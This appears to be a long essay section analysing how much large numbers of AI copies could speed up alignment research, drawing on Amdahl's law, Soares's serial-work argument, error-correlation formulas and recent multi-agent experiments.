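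Moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp both add labour without adding computing. Greenblatt argues that if the first change makes a company at least ten times as productive, the second should have a similar effect unless today's level of staffing is special. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp makes progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

The comparison allows for diminishing returns. Staff grows 5-fold in the first change, from 800 to 4,000 people, and 50-fold in the second, from 4,000 to 200,000. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the comparison is roughly like assuming a parallel exponent of 0.7 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 both come to about 3. If the exponent falls as the workforce grows, a single value such as 0.5 will be too pessimistic for small groups of copies and too optimistic for very large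 ones.

So the argument doesn't support assuming that research speeds up in proportion to headcount. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers at 50 times the speed, which gives it 2,500 times as much labour, and of higher quality, but its research speeds up only 20-fold. The AI Futures equations give a similar result for the same change. At λ = 0.5, 50 times as many coders provide 7.1 times as much effective labour, and working 50 times as fast raises that to 354 times. With α at 0.5 and experiment compute fixed, throughput rises 9.9-fold, before any improvement in research taste.

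Greenblatt also considers the economic objection that NormalCorp may already spend on staff and hardware in sensible proportions, in which case losing staff would hurt it much more than gaining staff would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat crop, but having a hundred times as much as usual wouldn't add much. Greenblatt doubts that today's proportions are special. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, and research has stayed productive throughout.

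A commenter on the post replied that the growth in computing power is weaker evidence than it seems. The most informative experiments may be those on models nearly as large as the largest ones, and the number of such experiments has not grown, because the largest models have grown too. The commenter doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could choose a smaller target and run many experiments near that size. They would use perhaps a thousandth of the training computation, a loss he equated to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At a 20-fold speed-up they would make up that loss in a few months, but only if the important discoveries are possible at the smaller size. Experiments that vary the amount of labour could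 help settle this factual disagreement.

Diminishing returns may also matter less if the workforce keeps growing. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which advances in one make the others more productive and higher economic output pays for further research. Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. They fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress, then automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as further tasks were automated fast enough.

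Tadepalli is less confident. He holds human staff and hardware fixed and finds that progress keeps accelerating by itself in 49% of his simulations. A lower λ makes that outcome less likely in his model, because the gain from each improvement in AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. His equation also has no upper limit on how many researchers can work at once, and Trammell wrote in July 2026 that no economist or AI forecaster had yet included such a limit in a model. If there are more copies than the available tools can coordinate, both results overstate how fast research would go.

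### From AI research in general to alignment

The forecasters built all of these models to predict how quickly AI becomes more capable, but alignment research may respond to extra labour quite differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of the field's tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. All three vary by field.

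One difference is that research on algorithms enlarges the research workforce by producing AI systems that are cheaper to run or work better. Discovering how to detect a deceptive model doesn't usually add researchers. The alignment workforce therefore grows mainly through progress in capabilities, which also brings the next, more dangerous system closer.

If copies speed up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment does not catch up. Suppose an alignment problem would take human researchers two years to solve, and the system that needs the solution would arrive in one. With everything 6.7 times as fast, the solution takes about three and a half months and the system arrives in less than two. To finish in time, the developer has to give alignment more of the labour or slow down its work on capabilities. Extra labour alone has a limited effect. If λ is 0.5 in both fields, nine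 times as many copies on alignment as on capabilities provide only three times the effective labour.

Alignment research probably needs less compute for experiments. Researchers can often fine-tune a finished model instead of training a new one, as Betley and colleagues did when they fine-tuned models on insecure code. Conceptual alignment research may need almost no experiments. In the AI Futures equations, that would mean an α near zero, so 10,000 times the labour would make research 100 times as fast, rather than 6.7 times. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Alignment researchers would then learn as little about it from experiments on small models as anyone could have learned about reasoning models from GPT-2.

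Research taste may also be harder to automate for alignment. In *AI 2027*, taste improves later than coding because feedback is slower and training data is scarcer. Both problems are likely to be worse where people disagree about what counts as a good result. If so, a developer could have millions of excellent AI coders working on alignment but little idea which of their experiments mattered.

Nobody has measured λ itself for alignment research. It could be fairly high when each copy can investigate a separate fault, but it could be low enough to cancel the advantage of needing no experiments when the work is a single long argument. With α at zero and λ at 0.2, 10,000 times the labour makes research only 6.3 times as fast.

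## Which alignment work has to be done in sequence?

Nate Soares thinks the most important alignment work is like that single long argument. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long researched alignment theory, and he made his case in two blog posts about human researchers. If he is right, alignment research lacks time most of all, and running many copies doesn't supply much of it.

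### Soares's argument

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares argues against people who justify making AI more capable by saying it helps alignment. He imagines one of them replying that few calendar years will remain once dangerous AI is close, but many more researcher-years, because the best minds will by then want to work on the problem. Plans that rely on copy counts rest on a similar hope, except that AI systems would supply the extra researcher-years.

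Soares answers with a toy model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years come in chunks that take five years each, and people can work on all of these chunks at once.
- The other 100 come in four chunks that take 25 years each, and no number of people can finish any of them sooner.

In this model, 40 people can finish in 25 years, with four working on the long chunks and the other 36 completing all the short ones. A million people would also need 25 years. Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away. In Soares's view, work that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because 24 years is too short for the long chunks. He concludes that serial labour is the bottleneck.

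Soares invented these numbers, so the model only shows what would follow if such long chunks exist. He argues that they do from the history of science. He thinks Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry probably required one person to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often advance by generations, as researchers build on subtly wrong concepts and their students learn enough to see the fault while still young enough to try something new. A field that needs three such advances will struggle to fit them into five years.

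As a rule of thumb, Soares considers alignment work more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, since many people can make observations at the same time. He considers it more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people studying how one artificial mind thinks, and his clearest example of serial work is developing a theory of minds and optimisation.

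Soares's second post, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), explains why he expects hiring to help so little. Researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He sees little stacking among people who can lead a research direction. He says the programmes of two of the best-known alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, have no synergy, and that adding a third researcher, John Wentworth, doesn't really speed up either of them. Each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction. Soares guesses that assistants and like-minded colleagues can make a leader about twice as fast, but his several attempts to get leaders to combine their efforts failed. He points out that if every direction would take 30 years to succeed, adding more directions doesn't bring the first success any closer.

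### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, computer designers similarly argued over whether to build faster computers by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) opposed the idea, observing that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping" that managed data, and that this work appeared sequential. He thought a specialised machine might cut that share in half, but very probably not to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

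Amdahl's paper has no equations, but other people turned his argument into a formula, now called Amdahl's law:

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

Here S is the speed-up, N is the number of workers, and s is the serial share, meaning the fraction of a single worker's time that goes into steps that have to follow one another. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. A serial share of 5% therefore caps the speed-up at 20:

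| Copies | Speed-up with a 5% serial share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 20.0 |

In Soares's toy model, the longest chain of sequential work takes 25 years out of 1,000 person-years, so 2.5% of the work determines the finishing date. Going from 1,000 copies to a million adds only 2%.

A parallel exponent of 0.5 would instead make a million copies 1,000 times as fast as one. Unlike Trammell's limit on how many researchers can work together, Amdahl's cap doesn't rise with better coordination tools. To finish sooner, a developer has to speed up the serial steps or eliminate some of them.

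Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three engineering and physics simulations with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. On 1,024 processors, the law gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson and his colleagues achieved 1,016 to 1,021. They had made the simulations larger to suit the machine, and serial steps such as loading the program didn't grow with them. Gustafson therefore calculated how much more work gets done in a fixed running time. If 1,000 processors spend 5% of their time on serial steps, they do about 950 times as much work as one processor would in the same time.

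Alignment research includes both kinds of job. Gustafson's law applies when a team has a month to look for faults in a new model, since 1,000 copies can examine nearly 1,000 times as many cases in that time. If the team instead needs the answer to one particular question before the model's release, Amdahl's law applies. Extra copies can do other useful work in the meantime, but the team still has to wait for its answer.

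### More copies or faster copies?

Suppose that an alignment programme would take one human researcher ten years, with two years of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, one year of experiments that have to follow one another, and seven years of work that many people can share. Unlimited copies working at human speed would cut the seven years to almost nothing, leaving three years. If the copies think ten times as fast, the serial thinking takes about ten weeks but the experiments still take a year, so the programme takes about 1.2 years.

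| Years to finish | Human speed | 10 times human speed | 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 10 copies | 3.7 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Unlimited copies | 3 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

One copy at ten times human speed finishes well before an unlimited number of copies at human speed. Ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed would count as the same workforce in Aschenbrenner's headcount, although the ten copies take 3.7 years and the single faster copy takes 1.9.

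Soares's argument is much stronger against many copies than against fast ones. If Soares's 25-year chunks consisted entirely of thinking, copies that do 15 months of work per calendar month, Finnveden's pace, could finish each one in 20 months.

Speed has diminishing returns too. Raising the speed of the copies in the table from ten times a person's to 100 times saves only about nine weeks, even with unlimited copies. Halving the time for experiments would save six months.

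### Why experiments take their own time

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes two ways in which training a model is serial. The software adjusts the model's weights after each batch of training text, so it has to finish one batch before starting the next. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order and then in reverse. As when running a model, the chips have to exchange results, so each batch takes a minimum amount of time. If a run has a million batches and each takes at least a second, training lasts at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the developer buys.

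Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could be with 2024 technology. Chips would spend much more of their time waiting once a run exceeded about 10²⁸ operations, and a run of more than about 10³¹ operations would be impossible. Better connections between chips might raise these limits a hundredfold at most. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, which would mean fewer steps, or models with fewer and wider layers. The estimates come from a theoretical model because testing them would take millions of chips.

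Epoch AI found in 2025 that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In the calculation behind this limit, the best length is one divided by the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If automated researchers made a year's normal progress in algorithms every five weeks, the best length would fall to about a month. But these runs would be shorter because they were smaller, so anyone who needed to know how a larger model behaves would still have to wait.

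Alignment researchers can avoid much of this wait by fine-tuning. Some of their experiments also speed up as the copies do, because a test of how an AI agent carries out a task takes less time when the agent works faster. Faster copies don't shorten experiments on people, though. A study of how relying on an AI adviser for six months affects someone's judgement, for example, still takes six months.

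Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that their company had 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the labour. They estimated that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

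The interviewed researchers expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because writing the code takes up much of the time they require. But one researcher noted that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, though it does improve GPT-4. Better planning could also reduce the number of experiments, since researchers sometimes realise only at the end that they asked the wrong question. The sample was small, with only five people from the interviewers' own networks, and the March 2024 interviews were about capabilities research rather than alignment.

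Trammell ruled out running every possible experiment at once for AI research as a whole, and even a small project would need far more experiments to work this way. Suppose a project has ten rounds of one experiment each, and each experiment has three possible outcomes that call for different follow-ups. There are then 29,524 possible experiments. Running them all at once would take the time of one round instead of ten, but would require nearly 3,000 times as many experiments. Someone would also have to list every follow-up in advance, which is hard when the most useful results are the surprising ones.

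Reasoning can have the same structure. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks of a hard puzzle depend on one another. Extra processors speed up a batch of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even though the two may need the same amount of computation.

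They make this precise with circuits, where width corresponds roughly to the number of processors and depth to the number of sequential steps. A problem is parallel if some circuit can solve it while its width grows no faster than a power of the problem's size and its depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. All other problems are "inherently serial". A circuit can sometimes solve a serial problem in fewer steps, but only by becoming exponentially wider.

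Liu and colleagues argue that answering mathematical questions is, in general, inherently serial. Their argument relies on a widely held assumption in complexity theory and applies to the hardest cases. Many particular questions may have a parallel solution or a good enough approximate answer. The theory makes it plausible that no realistic number of copies can replace some long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't identify any alignment question that needs one.

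### Objections to Soares

Soares's 30-year example assumes that every research direction takes equally long. Several readers of his second post objected that some directions will pay off sooner than others, so pursuing many makes the first success come sooner. If each direction is equally likely to succeed at any moment, with an average wait of 30 years, the average wait for the first success among n directions is 30/n years, or three years for ten directions. This is the same speedup as if the researchers' efforts on a single direction added up.

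The same formula gives 11 days for 1,000 directions, which is absurd, because any serious research programme takes some minimum time. Suppose each direction needs at least 20 years, plus an uncertain wait that averages ten more. Ten directions then take 21 years on average, and 1,000 take just over 20, because extra directions shorten only the uncertain wait.

Having many copies also makes it more likely that at least one research direction will work, provided that the copies pursue different directions and someone can recognise a success. If each direction has a 1% chance of being workable, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent directions is workable, and a 95% chance with 300.

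Soares's evidence about stacking comes from people, and copies of the same model may stack better because they would share their intuitions as well as their notes. He thinks researchers need an intuition to guide them, and that two people's intuitions rarely point the same way because there are so many possible directions. One reader with experience in academia guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would think about a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive.

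Other readers blamed the alignment community's habits. They thought its online forums reward people for inventing their own theories, whereas academic publishing forces researchers to build on earlier work. They also thought research groups undervalue good managers. A developer could correct these habits more easily in AI copies than in people.

But even perfect sharing doesn't shorten a chain of thought within one research direction. A thousand copies of the same researcher would understand one another very well, yet if the tenth idea depends on the ninth, they would all have to wait until one of them had the ninth. The rest could look up earlier work, check proofs and try out examples, which is the kind of help that Soares thinks might double a leader's speed.

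His point about generations also applies less clearly to AI. Developers can train a new model without waiting for students to grow up. But the new model would learn from the same literature as the old one, mistaken concepts included, so it might not bring the fresh view Soares expects from young researchers.

Another critic thinks Soares overrates deep thought and that good execution, which many workers can share, is often worth far more than original ideas. The critic argues that alignment research made much more progress from 2022 to 2024 than from 2005 to 2015, partly because more people joined the field. The comparison is hard to interpret, since researchers in the later period also had far more capable models to study. Parallel work may well have produced most of the useful results so far, but if making an AI system safe also requires one result that has to come from serial work, more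 parallel work can't replace it.

This disagreement is about whether alignment needs new concepts. If developers can make each generation of AI safe enough by finding and fixing faults, the serial part of the work may be short, and large numbers of copies would help a great deal. If that approach stops working for systems much more capable than people, developers may discover that they need serial work when they have little time left to do it.

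Theory may also be easier to divide than Soares's examples suggest. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is a non-profit that hopes to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. One of its researchers has described the parts of this programme, which differ greatly in how easily ARC could share them out:

- **Estimating a network's average output.** ARC wants methods that calculate this from the weights and do at least as well as running the network on random inputs. The researcher calls this work "extremely parallelizable". One academic could take transformers, the design behind today's language models, while another takes a different kind of computation.
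- **Handling real data.** ARC also needs estimates for the inputs that users actually send. Within a few months, this went from a problem that nobody at ARC knew how to approach to a series of definite technical questions. They still require too much background to hand to outsiders, though the researcher thinks ARC could change that with some work.
- **Deciding what to align a model to.** This requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment in general, and few people have both. ARC also won't be able to test its ideas on this for years.
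- **Detecting good behaviour that happens for the wrong reasons.** Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, so ARC has no definite problem to share out.

The first part became easy to divide only after ARC had found the principle behind it, about a year earlier. One of Soares's defenders similarly argued that engineering can employ enormous numbers of people once someone has worked out what to build. Large groups of AI agents have since produced new mathematics, a field where many open problems are already precisely stated.

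So theory seems to be serial mainly until someone finds a precise question, and often parallel after that. Each stage also helps with the other, as when ARC's technical progress clarified its overall approach and that led to further technical progress. Copies would probably help with the second and third parts of ARC's programme, because every copy could have a combination of backgrounds that few people now have. They would help least with problems that nobody can yet state.

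### How serial is each kind of work?

Soares's rule of thumb, together with the limits on experiments, suggests a rough classification:

| Kind of work | How serial | Why | What would shorten it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Low | Copies can try different attacks at the same time. Only the retest after a fix has to wait. | More copies |
| Interpretability experiments (studying the calculations inside a model) | Low to medium | Copies can study different parts of a model, but a surprising result can change what is worth examining next. | More copies, then faster ones |
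| Training interventions (changing how a model learns in order to change its behaviour) | Medium | Copies can test several versions side by side, but each run takes its own time and the next design depends on the results. | Shorter experiments |
| Theory | High until the question is precise, then often low | One new concept can change the whole problem. Once the question is clear, copies can work on separate cases. | Faster copies, then more copies |
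| Choosing what to measure | High | The other work depends on the choice, and researchers may learn only much later that a measure was misleading. | Better judgement and faster copies |

Work that divides easily can still form part of a serial process. Suppose a team spends four weeks finding a fault in a model, four weeks working out its cause and one week retraining the model, then starts again on the new version. Ten rounds take 90 weeks. With enough copies, finding the fault and explaining it might take a day each, but retraining would still take a week. Ten rounds would then take 90 days, which is seven times as fast. Even if the copies finished their part instantly, the process would be only nine times as fast, because of the retraining.

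Some kinds of work may also have to come before others. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help automate conceptual research, because a large number of copies could do a huge amount of work testing ways to evaluate what AI systems produce and to detect scheming. But if developers have to wait for those tests before they can trust AI systems with conceptual research, then conceptual research will start last, even though it is the most serial kind of work.

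## How much is lost to duplicated ideas and coordination?

Even when copies can share a piece of work, it goes faster only if they do different things. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave six AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same task and no way to see one another's work. Each agent edited a program that trains a small language model for five minutes, with the goal of making the trained model better at predicting text. Within their first two experiments, five of the six had found the same improvement, updating the model's weights after half as much text. The agents spent about a third of their combined budget on duplicated work.

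At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same weights that read the same text calculate the same probabilities, so an idea that is likely to occur to one copy is likely to occur to each of the others. Their outputs diverge as the random picks add up and as the copies read different things, such as the results of different experiments. But they still share any false beliefs left over from training, because they have the same weights.

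How much this matters depends on whether the copies are judging something together or searching for something new.

### Pooling judgements

Suppose a developer asks many copies to estimate the chance that a new model is scheming, then averages their answers. Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies from copy to copy, because those differences tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the part that all the copies share.

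Let σ² be the average squared error of a single answer, and r the correlation between the errors of any two copies. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the average of N answers has a squared error of

σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

With independent answers, r is zero and this falls to σ²/N. So N correlated copies are as accurate as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

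Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from each household.

| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent judgements never exceeds 1/r, however many copies there are. At r = 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judgements, and a million are worth about ten.

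A few extra answers from the same model can still improve accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five answers from the same model was right 74.7%.

The correlation also varies with the question. It is probably low for arithmetic slips, which copies make at random, and high where training has given every copy the same wrong idea. Shared mistakes are a particular problem for conceptual alignment research, where no experiment can expose them. Agreement among a thousand copies may be little better evidence for an argument than agreement among three or four.

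### Searching for ideas

The effective number is too pessimistic for a search, where a single copy with a good idea may be enough. What matters then is how many different ideas the copies produce between them. If each copy proposes one idea, and pᵢ is the probability that it proposes idea i, the expected number of distinct ideas from N copies is

Σ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N)

The term (1 − pᵢ)^N is the probability that all N copies miss idea i. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one copy finds the idea, and the sum runs over all possible ideas.

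Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, which a copy proposes with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4%, 0.9% and 0.1%. The last column shows the results if a copy were equally likely to propose each one.

| Copies | Distinct ideas, skewed | Distinct ideas, 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A thousand copies with skewed preferences find about as many different ideas as ten copies without skewed preferences. Roughly 800 of the thousand propose the same approach, and on average only one proposes the rarest.

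Extra copies keep helping a search long after they stop improving a pooled judgement. If the rarest approach is the one that works, a developer needs thousands of copies to be fairly sure of seeing it, and some way to recognise it among the others. But if each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an idea, a million copies together have only a 0.1% chance.

### How alike are the outputs of real models?

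For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

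Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would vary more.

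They also examined the best-known example from the original study, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest were spread over 36 other things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. This resembles the skewed example above, with one favourite and many rare alternatives. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

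Neither study tested research ideas, and a similarity score is not the r in the formula, so we can't use these results to convert a copy count into an effective number. They do suggest that randomness alone won't produce variety. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to produce more varied text, and 61% of pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8.

Other methods work better:

- **Changing the prompt.** Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety. The rare ideas were already there, so a prompt can draw them out without any retraining.
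- **Mixing models.** Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested agents on 11 optimisation problems with automatic scoring and found that different families of models reached structurally different solutions. A developer that runs a million copies of its single best model gives this up.
- **Keeping track of what has been tried.** In the full version of AutoScientists, agents record failed directions, and an agent that proposes two experiments has to choose two different directions. Starting from a program that earlier agents had already improved, a team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments. A single agent with the same list of failures found none in 100, and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success. The team did use more tokens.

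### The cost of coordination

Copies can avoid duplicating work by telling one another what they are doing, but this has a cost too. If every copy talks to every other copy, N copies need

N(N − 1)/2

channels. Four copies need 6, fourteen need 91, and a million need about 500 billion.

The number of tokens agents use to read one another's answers also grows quickly with the size of the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the total tokens a group uses when each agent reads every other agent's latest answer. If each answer is as long as the task description, five agents that answer, read one another's answers and then answer again use as many tokens as 20 separate attempts. With 1,000 agents, the same exchange uses as many tokens as about 500,000 attempts, or about 500 per agent.

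Hierarchy reduces the number of channels. If each coordinator handles ten others, a million copies need 111,111 coordinators in six levels and only about 1.1 million channels in total. But a message between distant copies may pass through eleven coordinators, and each of them may shorten it or leave out an important detail.

A shared record needs even fewer links, because each copy connects only to the record. But if a million copies each write a page, nobody can read it all. In AutoScientists, an agent first sees a list of items with their authors and dates, then opens only those relevant to its current task. The software also prevents two agents from claiming the same experiment, though they could still test the same idea under different descriptions.

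Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, stated what is now called Brooks's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He explained that experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the work up again, and everyone has more people to talk to. He added that some tasks can't be divided at all.

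The training problem mostly disappears with AI copies, because nobody has to stop work to teach a new one. Reading the project's notes still takes compute, since a thousand copies that each read 100,000 tokens process 100 million tokens in total. The problems of communicating and finding separate tasks for everyone remain. Brooks's law is therefore weaker for copies than for people, but a developer that adds copies faster than it can give them useful work will still waste them.

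### When do teams beat a single agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the largest controlled comparisons of single agents and teams. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members worked independently, one with a central coordinator, one whose members talked directly to one another, and one with both a coordinator and direct communication. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent had to itself.

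The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, teams whose members talked directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game where each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower, because no single agent had enough budget left to work through the whole plan. Coordinators also limited errors, which grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but 4.4-fold in teams whose coordinator checked the results before combining them.

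Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this held generally, teams would become less useful as models improved, which would be a problem for a plan based on millions of copies.

The exact 45% threshold may not be reliable. The statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it picks the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a test of the same threshold on customer-service tasks, where a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability, including below 45%. However, only two of the settings were clearly below the threshold, and replacing the simulated customer turned one tie into a ten-point win for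 the team of agents.

A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why discussion could hurt a capable group. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards

0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

A group that starts at 60% accuracy improves, while one that starts at 90% gets worse. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, debate among five agents reached 71.5% accuracy, below the 74.7% from a simple vote on the answers they gave before debating. The debate therefore took more computation and lowered accuracy.

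Other studies show the same pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine of them and found that teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model that could answer several times or had a similar budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than several answers from one model.

Most of those experiments gave every agent the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information in that case, though it can still help agents make better use of what they have. Researchers who have run different experiments, by contrast, have each learned something the others don't know.

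### What happens when agents share results?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out experiments, using 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The agents ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro, and each had its own graphics processing unit (GPU). In the full system, software chose one or two earlier solutions from a common pool for an agent to improve or combine. In a comparison version, eight agents started every solution from scratch. The scores are the average percentile the agents would have reached among the competitors.

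| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, building on its earlier solutions | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, with a common pool | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, with a common pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents without a common pool needed at most 24 hours to reach the level that one agent reached in 72. They hardly improved after that, so the extra agents saved calendar time but did not raise the final score much. With a common pool, eight agents ended up more than ten points higher. They also beat a single agent that had used the same total GPU time, by 7.5 points after 144 GPU-hours, probably because they tried several changes to a solution at once and were less likely to get stuck. Going from four agents to eight made no clear difference, given that each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

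Sharing also reduces the variety of ideas. In the experiments by Ann and colleagues, agents that read one another's complete solutions converged on similar proposals within a single round, and most stayed close to the first solution they saw. Ideas also narrowed among the agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments. The AIRA2 agents ran for three days, long enough for good solutions to spread and for other agents to build on them. Convergence happens immediately, so a short project may lose variety and end before it gets these benefits.

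How well a team of agents performs can depend on what they share and with whom. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents write fast GPU programs. They compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared their findings, and agents that shared findings and had different specialist roles. They tested each arrangement on four problems with two models, GPT-6-Astra and the less capable GPT-5.6-Luna.

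Sharing alone produced faster programs than independent agents did in five of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. In the other two, both with Luna, the programs were 31% and 13% slower. Adding roles produced the fastest program in all seven cases, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than with independent agents. In the eighth case, Luna failed to write a correct program under any arrangement. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

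In their system, a leader agent can pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, so that a single failure doesn't distract the whole team, but it can send a successful finding to any agent that might use it. Each finding comes with the conditions under which it worked, because a trick that speeds up one program may break another.

### Larger teams and longer runs

Gao and colleagues varied team size on three tasks. The usual AutoScientists team has nine agents, six that run experiments and three that analyse results and propose new experiments.

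| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in heart cells (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how mutations change the binding of the coronavirus spike protein (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

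The team of fourteen agents was not the best on any task. On the first task, the gap between nine and fourteen agents could be due to chance, because three runs with nine agents ranged from 0.830 to 0.867. The decline on the spike-protein task is much larger. On the third task, fourteen agents did worse than two despite running almost the same number of experiments.

Larger teams could still save time where quality was equal. Gao and colleagues estimate that, if all the agents in a team could run at once, two agents would need about 26 rounds of work on the language-model task and nine would need about eight. The larger team would therefore finish a little over three times as fast with four and a half times as many agents.

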